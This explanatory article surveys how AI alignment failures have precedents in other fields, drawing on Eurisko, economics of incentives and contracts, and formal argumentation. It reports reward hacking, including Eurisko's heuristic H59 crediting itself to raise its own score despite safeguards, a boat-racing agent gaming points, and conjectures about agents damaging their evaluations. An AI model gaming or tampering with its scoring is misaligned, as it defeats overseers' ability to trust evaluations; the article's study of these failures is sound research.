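# Finding precedents for AI failure modes in the literature of other fields

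## What it means to search other fields for precedents

Searching other fields for precedents means deliberately looking for earlier analyses of the kinds of failure that AI alignment researchers study. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) defines alignment as the field dedicated to ensuring that AI benefits humans, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) places it within the wider discipline of AI safety. One such failure is a cleaning robot that earns a point for each gram of dust it picks up and learns to empty its bag on the carpet and start again. Economists and security engineers have long studied similar failures under other names, and an alignment researcher who does not know those names may repeat work that is already published.

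An early case comes from AI research itself. Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was developing Eurisko, a program for discovering new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. He used it to design fleets for Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on futuristic warships. Eurisko won the American national tournament in July 1981 and won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament.

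Most entrants brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It usually lost more ships than it sank in the first exchange of fire, but still had dozens left when the enemy had none. Other features of the design depended on quirks in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and crewed them with 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The fleet also included one tiny boat that ordinary ships could not hit. Lenat's last opponent surrendered after Lenat pointed out that this boat could hold the line while the other ships withdrew for repairs, and that the battle would then in effect begin again, as often as necessary.

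Lenat called these finds "loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen, and thought few of them had any bearing on real naval design. The organisers banned repairs and changed other rules, but this opened new loopholes, and Eurisko won again with very fast ships that had no armour. Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

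How much of this the program did is debatable. Lenat went through its output after about every twelve hours of running time, weeding out bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a forum post, goes further and suggests that Lenat won with Eurisko as his calculating tool. The dispute matters less here than it does to the history of machine discovery, because a search for winning designs found the gap between the written rules and their purpose, whoever deserves more of the credit.

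A second episode in the same paper is closer to present concerns. Eurisko gave each heuristic a score called Worth, with a maximum of about 1,000. One new heuristic, H59, soon reached 999, and Lenat at first could not see what it did so well. He then found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. A safeguard was hard to devise because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard written in it. As a remedy, Lenat added a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

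Alignment researchers now call such behaviour specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and gives the example of King Midas, who got the golden touch he asked for and could no longer eat. Victoria Krakovna also compiled a list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, with separate entries for Eurisko's fleets and for the heuristic that claimed authorship. Both entries came from people who already knew the story. A researcher who had never heard of Eurisko would not have found Lenat's paragraph on H59 by searching for "reward" or "specification", because it contains neither word.

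### The proposal to mine technical research

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, ghostwheel, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposed systematically searching the technical literature of AI for "unintentional" safety research, meaning work that bears on safety although it was not done for that purpose. The proposal's opening example was Eurisko. Safety researchers had already taken a good deal from that literature, including early demonstrations of reward misspecification (training an agent on a measure that differs from what is wanted), but only informally. A deliberate search might reveal problems sooner and leave more time to work on them.

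There are two further reasons to search outside the safety field, both related to size. AI researchers published hundreds of thousands of papers in English between 2010 and 2020, and anyone who skims titles or searches by keyword will miss findings with no obvious connection to safety. ghostwheel estimated that the safety field had fewer than 400 full-time researchers, compared with 15,920 people who submitted papers to a single AI conference in 2019, and worried that such a small group, publishing largely on one forum, would come to think alike. Outside results could also test the group's expectations about future systems.

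The proposal considers three ways of searching the literature. Hiring experts seemed impractical because too few people were qualified and most of them would rather do something else. Crowdsourcing might bring in too many bad suggestions, as happens with police tip lines. The third option was to train a language model to flag promising papers and explain their relevance, with safety researchers correcting its choices. ghostwheel doubted that the models of the day understood research well enough, and also worried about mistakes in the corrections. The model could learn to withhold a whole category of findings if reviewers overlooked a real one, or to pursue false leads if they overrated a weak one.

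The doubt about machine reading has become outdated faster than the doubt about human judgement. In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader describes running that whole literature through Anthropic's Claude models, using a cheaper model for about 70% of it to limit the cost. One person can now afford to have a literature read on this scale. However, the writer advises against relying much on the model's novelty scores, and the papers all came from AI safety, the field least likely to contain an overlooked analysis from another field.

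ghostwheel also concedes that the safety field may not have missed anything important. Eurisko cannot settle that point, since safety researchers did know about it. The case for building a search tool has to rest on work that they overlooked, and much of that is likely to lie outside AI altogether, in fields whose vocabulary differs more than Lenat's does. The aim is also narrower than that of literature-based discovery, which joins separate papers to infer something that nobody has published. A precedent is already in print.

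### Three tests for a precedent

A paper from another field counts as a precedent if it predates the alignment work it resembles, addresses a problem with the same causal structure, and contains a result that transfers to alignment.

Date is the easiest test to apply, and it still excludes some papers that look like precedents. A 2024 economics paper that borrows its central idea from alignment research will match an alignment query very well, but it is not a precedent because it came after that research.

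Sameness of structure needs a definition. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, supply one in a study of how to find ideas that can move between fields. They describe a research problem as a set of objects *O* and a set of relations *R* among them. An analogy between a problem *q* and an earlier problem *d* consists of a mapping *M*, which pairs objects of *q* with objects of *d*, and the set *S* of relations that survive the pairing:

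*S* = { *r*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₖ) in *R*_q such that *r*(*M*(*o*₁), …, *M*(*o*ₖ)) is in *R*_d }

When an AI agent raises its reward by editing the log that determines the reward, the agent corresponds to H59, the reward to Worth, and the log to the list of discoverers. The relations between them are the same: H59 can write to the list, the list determines Worth, and a high Worth keeps H59 in use.

Jung and colleagues ask for at least two paired objects and one surviving relation. That may be enough for their purpose of finding ideas worth borrowing, but for a failure mode, the surviving relations must include the ones that produce the failure. For example, an archivist can write in a catalogue, just as the agent can write in its log, but this causes no failure in the archive because the archivist's pay does not depend on the catalogue.

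Jung and colleagues treat transfer as a separate requirement. The earlier paper's method, finding or formulation must help to solve the present problem once someone has used the mapping to translate it. H59 meets this requirement because Lenat gives a reason why ordinary safeguards fail and a remedy that others can test, which is to keep the scoring code out of reach of whatever it scores. The tournament offers less help. It suggests that closing known loopholes leaves others open, but the evidence comes from only one game and one rule change.

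Most links between fields fail somewhere along this path. Jung and colleagues collected pairs of papers in which one cites the other but the two share no topic, and had a language model judge whether an idea had really crossed over. The model rejected about 91% of the pairs, mostly because the citing paper mentioned the other only as background. An author had already connected the papers in each of these pairs. Among papers that nobody has yet connected, there are presumably many more false analogies, which are resemblances that do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

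### The steps of a search

A search has five steps: state the problem, describe it neutrally, retrieve, rerank and check.

Stating the problem means saying what goes wrong and how, as in "a trained agent gets a high reward by editing its reward log". The neutral description removes the field's own terms, as in "a component that stays in use only while its recorded score is high can change the record". This description would fit both H59 and a clerk who keeps the accounts that determine the clerk's bonus.

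Retrieval compares this description with a library of texts. Keyword search counts shared words. Semantic retrieval uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts judged similar get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists when one draws them as arrows:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

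The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the description of the self-scoring component has the embedding (4, 3), a paper on salespeople who book fake orders has (3, 4), and a guide to varnishing tables has (−3, 4). Each arrow has length 5, so the similarity between the description and the sales paper is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the similarity between the description and the varnishing guide is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0.

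The library's contents matter as much as the arithmetic. Lenat's paper is 38 pages long, and its abstract lists eight areas of application but doesn't mention loopholes or H59. A search that embeds only abstracts is unlikely to find either episode. Splitting papers into passages would help, but it would make the library much larger.

Reranking is a slower, more careful reading of the first search results, so it can't recover a paper that the search missed. In *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026), a study of how to find analogies for teaching, a language model picks the best three of the ten candidates with the closest embeddings. Reranking is useful because embeddings tend to reflect the words and objects in a text more than the relations between them. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) documents that tendency in both mathematics and records of AI agents' actions. In that study, reranking recovered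 much of the loss, but most of the gap on the hardest items remained.

Checking a precedent means reading the original source and applying the three tests to it, because summaries can be wrong. Some later accounts of Eurisko describe its 1981 ships as stationary and defenceless, but Lenat describes most of them as slow and heavily armoured; the unarmoured fleet came a year later. Anyone who used those accounts to explain why the 1981 fleet won would be explaining the wrong design.

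### Measuring a search

One of ghostwheel's open questions was how to tell whether the mining was working. The standard method is to run queries whose right answers are already known and score the results. Suppose a library holds four precedents for some problem, and a search returns ten papers, including three of the four. The table compares two orders in which those ten papers might appear.

| Measure | What it gives | Precedents at ranks 1, 4 and 10 | Precedents at ranks 8, 9 and 10 |
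|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of returned papers that are precedents | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| Recall | Share of existing precedents that the search returned | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Hit-at-3 | 1 if the top three include a precedent, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average precision | Mean, over all four precedents, of the precision at each one's rank | 0.45 | 0.16 |

Average precision is higher when precedents appear earlier in the ranking. In the first ordering, the precision is 1/1 at rank 1, 2/4 at rank 4 and 3/10 at rank 10. The missing precedent counts as zero, so the four values average 0.45. Hit-at-*k* is the same test as hit-at-3, but with any cut-off *k*. Over many queries, the reported result is the share that score 1.

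Recall matters most in a search for precedents, because a researcher can discard irrelevant papers but has no way of noticing a relevant one that the search missed. Researchers will read only so many results, so many studies report recall within the first ten. Jung and colleagues did this for 1,300 queries, each with one correct paper among 151 candidates, so recall at ten is the same as hit-at-ten, the share of queries for which the correct paper appears in the first ten results. Chance would give 10/151, or about 0.07. The best of eleven retrievers reached 0.26, and a language model used as a reranker reached 0.81.

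The reranker was given all 151 candidates. In a library of millions of papers, it would receive only the few that retrieval passed on, and the retrievers in that study would usually not rank the right paper among the first ten.

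## How earlier work gets missed

Researchers in every science publish things that others have already published. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this is the normal pattern of discovery. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 "multiples", his word for discoveries that two or more people made independently, and 179 of them had two discoverers. Merton thought the true number of multiples was far higher, because a scientist who learns of an earlier result often drops the work and leaves no record of the duplication. His own theory was a multiple, which writers had been proposing since the early nineteenth century, often without knowing of one another.

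Merton argued that once the necessary knowledge exists and a problem attracts attention, several people are likely to reach the same answer. Some of the multiple discoveries he studied were nearly simultaneous, so nobody could have avoided them by reading more. Others came years apart, and these are the rediscoveries that matter here. Merton saw some use in duplication, because a result that several people reach has a better chance of being noticed. The loss from missing earlier work is greatest when that work also records which remedies failed.

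### Names, citations, forums and rewards

The most obvious cause is that researchers use different names for the same idea. Stephen Casper's *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023) gives an example from interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Safety researchers call such neurons "polysemantic" and explain them by "superposition", in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Other machine-learning researchers had been writing about this under the name "entanglement" since 2012 and had developed training methods to reduce it. Casper also found related ideas under the names "distributed coding" (1989) and "semantic bottlenecking" (2019).

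Casper believes that the safety researchers who popularised "polysemantic" knew about the older work on entanglement, though they said little about it. Their choice of term then made that work harder for later readers to find. Better search would have helped those readers more than the researchers themselves.

Some of Casper's other comparisons are more contentious. He describes deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers would reject, as almost the same technical problem as a trojan. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later triggers. A commenter objected that deception depends on the reasoning behind an action and need not produce the sharp change in behaviour that trojan detectors look for. If so, some of the relations that make the detectors work do not hold for deceptive alignment.

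Citations also keep readers inside their own field. *What Is AI Safety?* points out that disciplinary boundaries influence what researchers read and whom they work with. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) measures the effect in three neighbouring AI research communities: language processing, machine learning and computer vision. Across 573,126 citation links, each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would have if authors had chosen papers at random. At those rates, if a community had written 30% of the papers, 63% to 81% of its citations would be to its own work. Every pair of communities cited each other less often than chance would predict. Much of this is reasonable, since someone writing about translation will find other papers on translation more useful. But anyone who searches by following references will rarely leave the field, even when a neighbouring field uses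 much the same methods.

Two recent studies look at the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. One of them, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), used a language model to classify 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The model classified 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers as never referring to the other field. Both fields work on badly chosen metrics and on models that nobody can explain, so researchers in each had something to learn from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a sample of the model's scores for how deeply papers engaged with the other field. Agreement was modest until they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. These checks didn't cover the simpler classification behind the 60% and 75% figures.

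Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Part of that figure comes from the method, which classifies authors by the keywords in their papers, because co-authors share the keywords of any paper they wrote together. Roytburg and Miller also caution that people who never collaborate may still read each other. Neither study counts references to economics, engineering or other older disciplines, so the evidence for a gap there is less direct.

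Publication on forums is a third cause. In 2022 Kirchner and colleagues collected about 6,000 alignment texts, including 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and 707 preprints. They used an algorithm to group the texts into five clusters based on embeddings of their titles and abstracts, and labelled the clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly as preprints. Since 2017, output on the two platforms had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400. These figures are dated, but they cover the years in which much of the field's vocabulary took shape.

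A forum post can be published without review by a referee from another field, who might notice a missing reference. Commenters catch some of these omissions. Under Casper's post, for example, a reader pointed out that causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, resembled existing research on causal abstraction. But these corrections come after publication, and only from people who read the forum.

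The 2022 project also shows how a search tool can reproduce a field's boundaries. Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish alignment preprints from other preprints that alignment researchers had cited. Given one of each, it would score the alignment preprint higher about 75% of the time. This suited its purpose of finding new alignment papers. Someone looking for precedents would want nearly the opposite, because the
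 papers it was trained to reject were outside work that alignment researchers had thought worth citing.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed the peer-reviewed literature on AI safety. They searched two academic databases on 1 November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 of the 2,783 results. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practice. Work on controlling agents under constraints resembles control theory, work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and work on adversarial attacks resembles cybersecurity.

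The themes are similar, but the review does not count how often the 383 papers cite the older fields, so it does not show whether AI researchers inherited these ideas or rediscovered them. Some system-safety engineers complain that AI researchers neglect their methods. The review's database search also required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which would exclude many papers on the same problems under other names. Work on undesirable behaviour, including agents that bypass their own reward signals as Lenat's H59 did, was the smallest of the review's eight risk groups.

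Researchers' incentives make these problems worse. Merton observed that science gives recognition to whoever is first, so researchers have little to gain from finding that someone preceded them. Casper reports often hearing safety researchers advise junior colleagues to start projects rather than concentrate on reading. Some forum contributors add that inventing their own formalism is more fun than building on someone else's and earns more votes. These accounts are anecdotal, but the pressure also exists outside forums. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports that papers funded by Big Tech are also more biased towards recent work, which makes them less likely to cite an analysis from the 1980s.

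### Debate and formal argumentation

A 2024 audit on LessWrong compared four alignment topics with academic research. It matched interpretability with formal verification (mathematically proving that a system has some property), value alignment with social choice theory and reasoning about preferences, and AI debate with formal work on argumentation. The fourth topic, cooperation between AI systems, was largely an exception because its main agenda paper already covered the related research well. The audit was a quick survey by someone who knew the academic literature. It can show that there are gaps in how alignment work covers related research, but four hand-picked topics are weak evidence of how common those gaps are.

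The case of debate is easy to check in the original papers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a human to answer alone. Two systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one of the paper's examples, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow only this line of argument, not everything that could be said about the two places.

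The paper's theory comes from computational complexity. It replaces the human with a judge limited to polynomial-time computation, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If such a judge checks an answer by itself, it can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, it can handle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The reference list includes work on games, machine learning and biased reasoning, as well as a radio programme called *Debatable*, but nothing on formal argumentation.

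That field already had more than two decades of results. In 1995 Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue, including persuasion, which aims to resolve a conflict of opinion. In the same year Phan Minh Dung published a theory of which arguments survive when some attack others. Henry Prakken's 2006 survey of persuasion dialogues is the closest to AI debate. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes Prakken's framework as allowing six kinds of move, such as claiming, asking why and conceding. The framework also gives each speaker a commitment store, which records the claims that the speaker currently stands by.

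Kovařík and Carey (2019) made the connection in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a year after the original proposal. Their model of debate specifies which statements are possible, which are legal at each point, when the debate ends and how the debaters are rewarded. They call Prakken's language "particularly suitable" for their purposes. The table compares the three approaches.

| Part of the debate | Irving and colleagues | Prakken | Kovařík and Carey |
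|---|---|---|---|
| Possible statements | Any sentence of moderate length | Six kinds of move | Any set the designer chooses |
| Legal replies | Speakers alternate up to a limit | A protocol governs turns and replies | A rule based on the question, both answers and all earlier statements |
| Commitments | No formal record | A store for each speaker | Suggested as an extension |
| Standard of success | The judge chooses the true, useful answer | The speakers resolve their disagreement | The winning answer is close to the truth |

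The older work fits the last row least well. Kovařík and Carey used game theory to study when a debate leads a limited judge to the truth. In their simplest model, the debaters can only reveal facts, one at a time, and each gets *N* turns. They prove, without using anything from Prakken, that the debate always reaches the truth under optimal play if the answer depends on no more than *N* facts, because either debater could reveal all the relevant facts alone.

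Commitments would help where there are too many facts to reveal. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. Each claim limits what its speaker can say next without contradiction, until they disagree about a pixel that the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey thought commitments were critical to the success of debate and cited Prakken for rules for updating them, but left commitments for future work.

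In the same literature search, they also considered Dung's theory and, with good reason, judged it less relevant. It concentrates on reasoning in which speakers can withdraw claims, and it takes the arguments and the relations between them as given, whereas they wanted to study how arguments relate to the world. The audit gives a more optimistic view of the field as a whole, stating that argumentation researchers had thoroughly studied which strategies lead the parties to accept true claims. It does not determine whether those results hold when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

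Both lines of research have continued. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate protocol with worst-case guarantees for questions on which human judgements are stable enough. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* applies Prakken's rules to political debates between language models and people, and *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) traces the theory of argument back to Aristotle. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) draws on a third field, mediation research, because a debater who lies can win by being more convincing. It instead has the judge help the two sides find and check the point on which they differ.

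### Is the older work worth finding?

One reader of the audit compared its complaint to asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite research on mice. Psychologists should know that such research exists, but not every paper needs a paragraph about it. The audit's author answered that nobody has to cite everything related, and asked only for a quick literature search using similar keywords. Such a search works only when the two fields use similar terms. Searching for "debate" and "argument" would probably have led to Prakken, but searching for "polysemantic" would not have led to the early papers on entanglement.

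Another defence is that alignment is too young to have settled results to build on. Kirchner and colleagues noted in 2022 that the field lacked unifying paradigms and had no accepted division into subfields. This helps explain why alignment researchers often start afresh instead of extending one another's work, but it is a weaker excuse for overlooking mature fields. Casper argues, for instance, that explaining a network's mechanisms is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification. Program synthesis has textbooks on why the task is so hard. However, a commenter who found the link plausible thought "reinventing" was much too strong a word for what interpretability researchers were doing.

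The field's youth does create a difficulty, because researchers cannot tell whether an old result applies until they have stated their own problem precisely. Kovařík and Carey could explain why Dung's theory did not suit them because they had already defined a debate and its purpose. Their discussion of Prakken and Dung is one paragraph in the related-work section, about as much as the audit called for.

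## Economics: rewards, contracts and preferences

Economists and management researchers analysed reward misspecification decades before AI safety researchers did, and alignment researchers have known some of that work from early on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), which set much of the field's early agenda, credits the economics literature with Goodhart's law, a name that has since become common in alignment papers. The older work also covered when a faulty measure does harm and how to limit the damage, but those ideas have spread more slowly among alignment researchers.

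### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

In 1975 the management researcher Steven Kerr published an article about organisations that pay for one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. His updated version, Kerr (1995), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid ones usually kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The annual pay rise was 5% for outstanding work, 4% for ordinary work and 3% for gross negligence. But three absences in six months cost an employee the whole 4% or 5%, so the company got attendance rather than the performance it hoped for.

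Kerr suggests four causes. Managers like simple numbers, they overvalue whatever is easy to see, and they sometimes put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. The fourth cause is hypocrisy, since the people in charge may be getting what they really want, whatever they claim. Alignment researchers usually assume that designers act in good faith, so hypocrisy has no obvious place in their work. Kerr's main advice is to find out what the current system actually rewards.

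OpenAI ran into Kerr's problem in 2016, when it trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. The agent went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race.

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, also in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real correlations that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, rather than spurious ones. Goodhart's regularities are sound until someone acts on them, whereas in the insurance case complaints were a poor guide to accuracy from the start. The popular version of the law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, obscures this difference.

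Alignment researchers have developed Goodhart's version further than Kerr's. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) credits Goodhart with the observation and describes a typical pattern in which the true reward rises at first and then drops while the proxy, or substitute measure, keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the law as a starting point for new training algorithms. It also cites a 2023 paper by Hennessy and Goodhart himself on machine-learning models that evaluate people's actions. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), states the general condition that a reward is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective.

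The psychologist Donald Campbell studied what happens when governments use statistics to judge social programmes. In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he proposed that the more an indicator influences decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on children's test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test, arguing that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test. Some American police forces, judged by the share of crimes they solved, offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when planners set targets by weight and the smallest when planners counted nails.

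Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", but he drew practical suggestions from it. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, so Campbell wanted to build such watchdogs into the system. He also proposed studying indicators that seemed to resist corruption, such as the census. Like many people, he assumed that using several imperfect indicators would help, though he noted that an earlier author doubted it. Designers of reward models who combine several scores make the same assumption.

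### The multitask model

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why with a model in which a principal wants work done and an agent divides effort among several tasks. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but critics feared they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

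A small version of the model shows how this happens. A teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, *t*₁, and creative thinking, *t*₂, so as to maximise

*b*·*t*₁ + *s*·*t*₂ − ½*t*₁² − ½*t*₂² − γ·*t*₁·*t*₂

The school pays a bonus *b* for each unit of *t*₁ and nothing for *t*₂, but the teacher gets satisfaction *s* from each unit of *t*₂. The squared terms make each task more tiring the more of it the teacher does. The last term links the tasks: if γ is positive, effort on one makes the other more tiring. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

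*t*₁ = (*b* − γ*s*) / (1 − γ²)  and  *t*₂ = (*s* − γ*b*) / (1 − γ²)

provided that neither result is negative. Let γ = 0.5 and *s* = 1. With a bonus of 1, the teacher puts 0.67 into each task. With a bonus of 2, the teacher puts 2 into basic skills and nothing into creative thinking. If the school values *t*₁ + 3*t*₂, the value of the teaching falls from 2.67 to 2, even though effort on the tested subject has tripled. The table shows how much depends on γ.

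| Link between tasks | Efforts with a bonus of 1 | Value to school | Efforts with a bonus of 2 | Value to school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (γ = 0.5) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 2.67 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| They are independent (γ = 0) | 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 and 1 | 5 |
| They help each other (γ = −0.5) | 2 and 2 | 8 | 3.33 and 2.67 | 11.33 |

With these values, a bigger bonus does harm only when γ is above one third. The general formula in Holmstrom and Milgrom also compares the direct value of the paid task with the value lost on the unpaid one, but allows for noisy measurement and agents who dislike risk.

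Their first proposition shows that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. For example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful. The builder can move attention freely between the two, and work done without any care is worthless. On a fixed wage, the builder is willing to work up to a certain point and to divide that time as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder would attend only to finishing on time, so the homeowner does better to offer none.

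Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss remedies other than cutting the bonus. An employer can restrict activities that compete with the unmeasured work, or give the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. They cite fast-food restaurants as a case that fits the model. Franchisees, who benefit from the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives.

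Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI and acknowledge that its central insight "is not new in economics". They assume that an output has *N* kinds of quality and that the evaluation covers only *K* of them. They prove that an agent partly driven by the evaluation puts less effort than is ideal into the kinds that the evaluation does not cover. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the evaluation adds weight to some qualities and none to others. With AI, engineers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality, whereas an employer can rarely see a worker's incentives so precisely. Before the system is released, they can divide the resulting weight on each quality by the designer's own weight to get an index of where to expect distortion. The designer's weights still have to come from experts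 or user surveys, and two of the behaviours that the index explains, flattery and padding, were already well known.

Wang and Huang's result on tools is more distinctive. If every pair of tools can interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 things to get right (10 tools and 45 pairs), and one with 20 tools has at least 210 (20 tools and 190 pairs). A developer who can run only five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the first total and 48% of the second. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from gaming an evaluation to damaging it, and name this stage after Campbell. Lenat's H59 had very little capability but did something similar when it wrote itself into the list that determined its score.

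### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, was the fullest early attempt to bring economics into alignment. It compares a reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers had long accepted that nobody can write such a contract, because people fail to foresee situations, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Reward designers face similar limits, except that their obstacle is unsolved learning problems rather than what courts can verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecification as routine and ask how to design a reward that is bound to be incomplete.

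In economics, the multitask model suggests that a self-driving car may need a deliberately weak reward for speed if its reward for considerate driving is unreliable. Research on property rights suggests "selling the firm to the agent", which for a photo-tagging system would mean rewarding it for the wider success of the social network as well as for correct tags. Less intuitively, work on authority warns that better-informed oversight can have a drawback, because an agent has less reason to learn about its surroundings if its principal has both the right to overrule it and the information needed to do so.

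Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take the idea they consider most important from law. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A person hired to do the same job would walk round it, because human contracts include implied terms. A person who broke the vase might have to pay for it or lose the job, and would probably feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system needs to predict which actions its community would condemn and count the condemnation as a reason against them. They do not propose giving it a fixed list of norms, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies.

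The comparison is weakest where contract theory depends on bargaining, because human agents have their own interests, while an AI system's goal is chosen by its designer. The paper argues that any gap between the stated reward and the intended one still creates a conflict of interest, but it treats agents that resist correction as a more speculative case. In that case, economics suggests that the original reward affects how hard it will be to persuade the system to accept a new one.

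The 2018 paper was not a rediscovery, because one of its authors came from the older field. Its long reference list does not include Kerr, Goodhart or Campbell. The authors may still have known of them, but the omission shows that a collaborator can introduce one body of work without introducing related work. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the implications of incomplete contracting for language models as underexplored. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites both the multitask model and the 2018 paper, so readers can now find the connection by following its references. New names still appear, however. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", two recent terms for AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals, describe behaviour that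 economists had already defined in mechanism design, the study of how to set rules for self-interested agents.

### An audit of the principal-agent literature

A dispute that began in 2019 tested whether this literature had any bearing on catastrophe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, until people lose control of events. Some systems would also learn to seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this scenario did not fit what economists knew about agents. He understood Christiano to be predicting enormous agency rents, the extra gains that agents make because others cannot see everything they know and do.

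Hanson pointed out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as clever as possible, yet still find that they earn only modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and suspected that the child would be better off with more capable ones. He did not claim to rule out a catastrophe, but thought that anyone who considered AI a special case should have to argue for that view.

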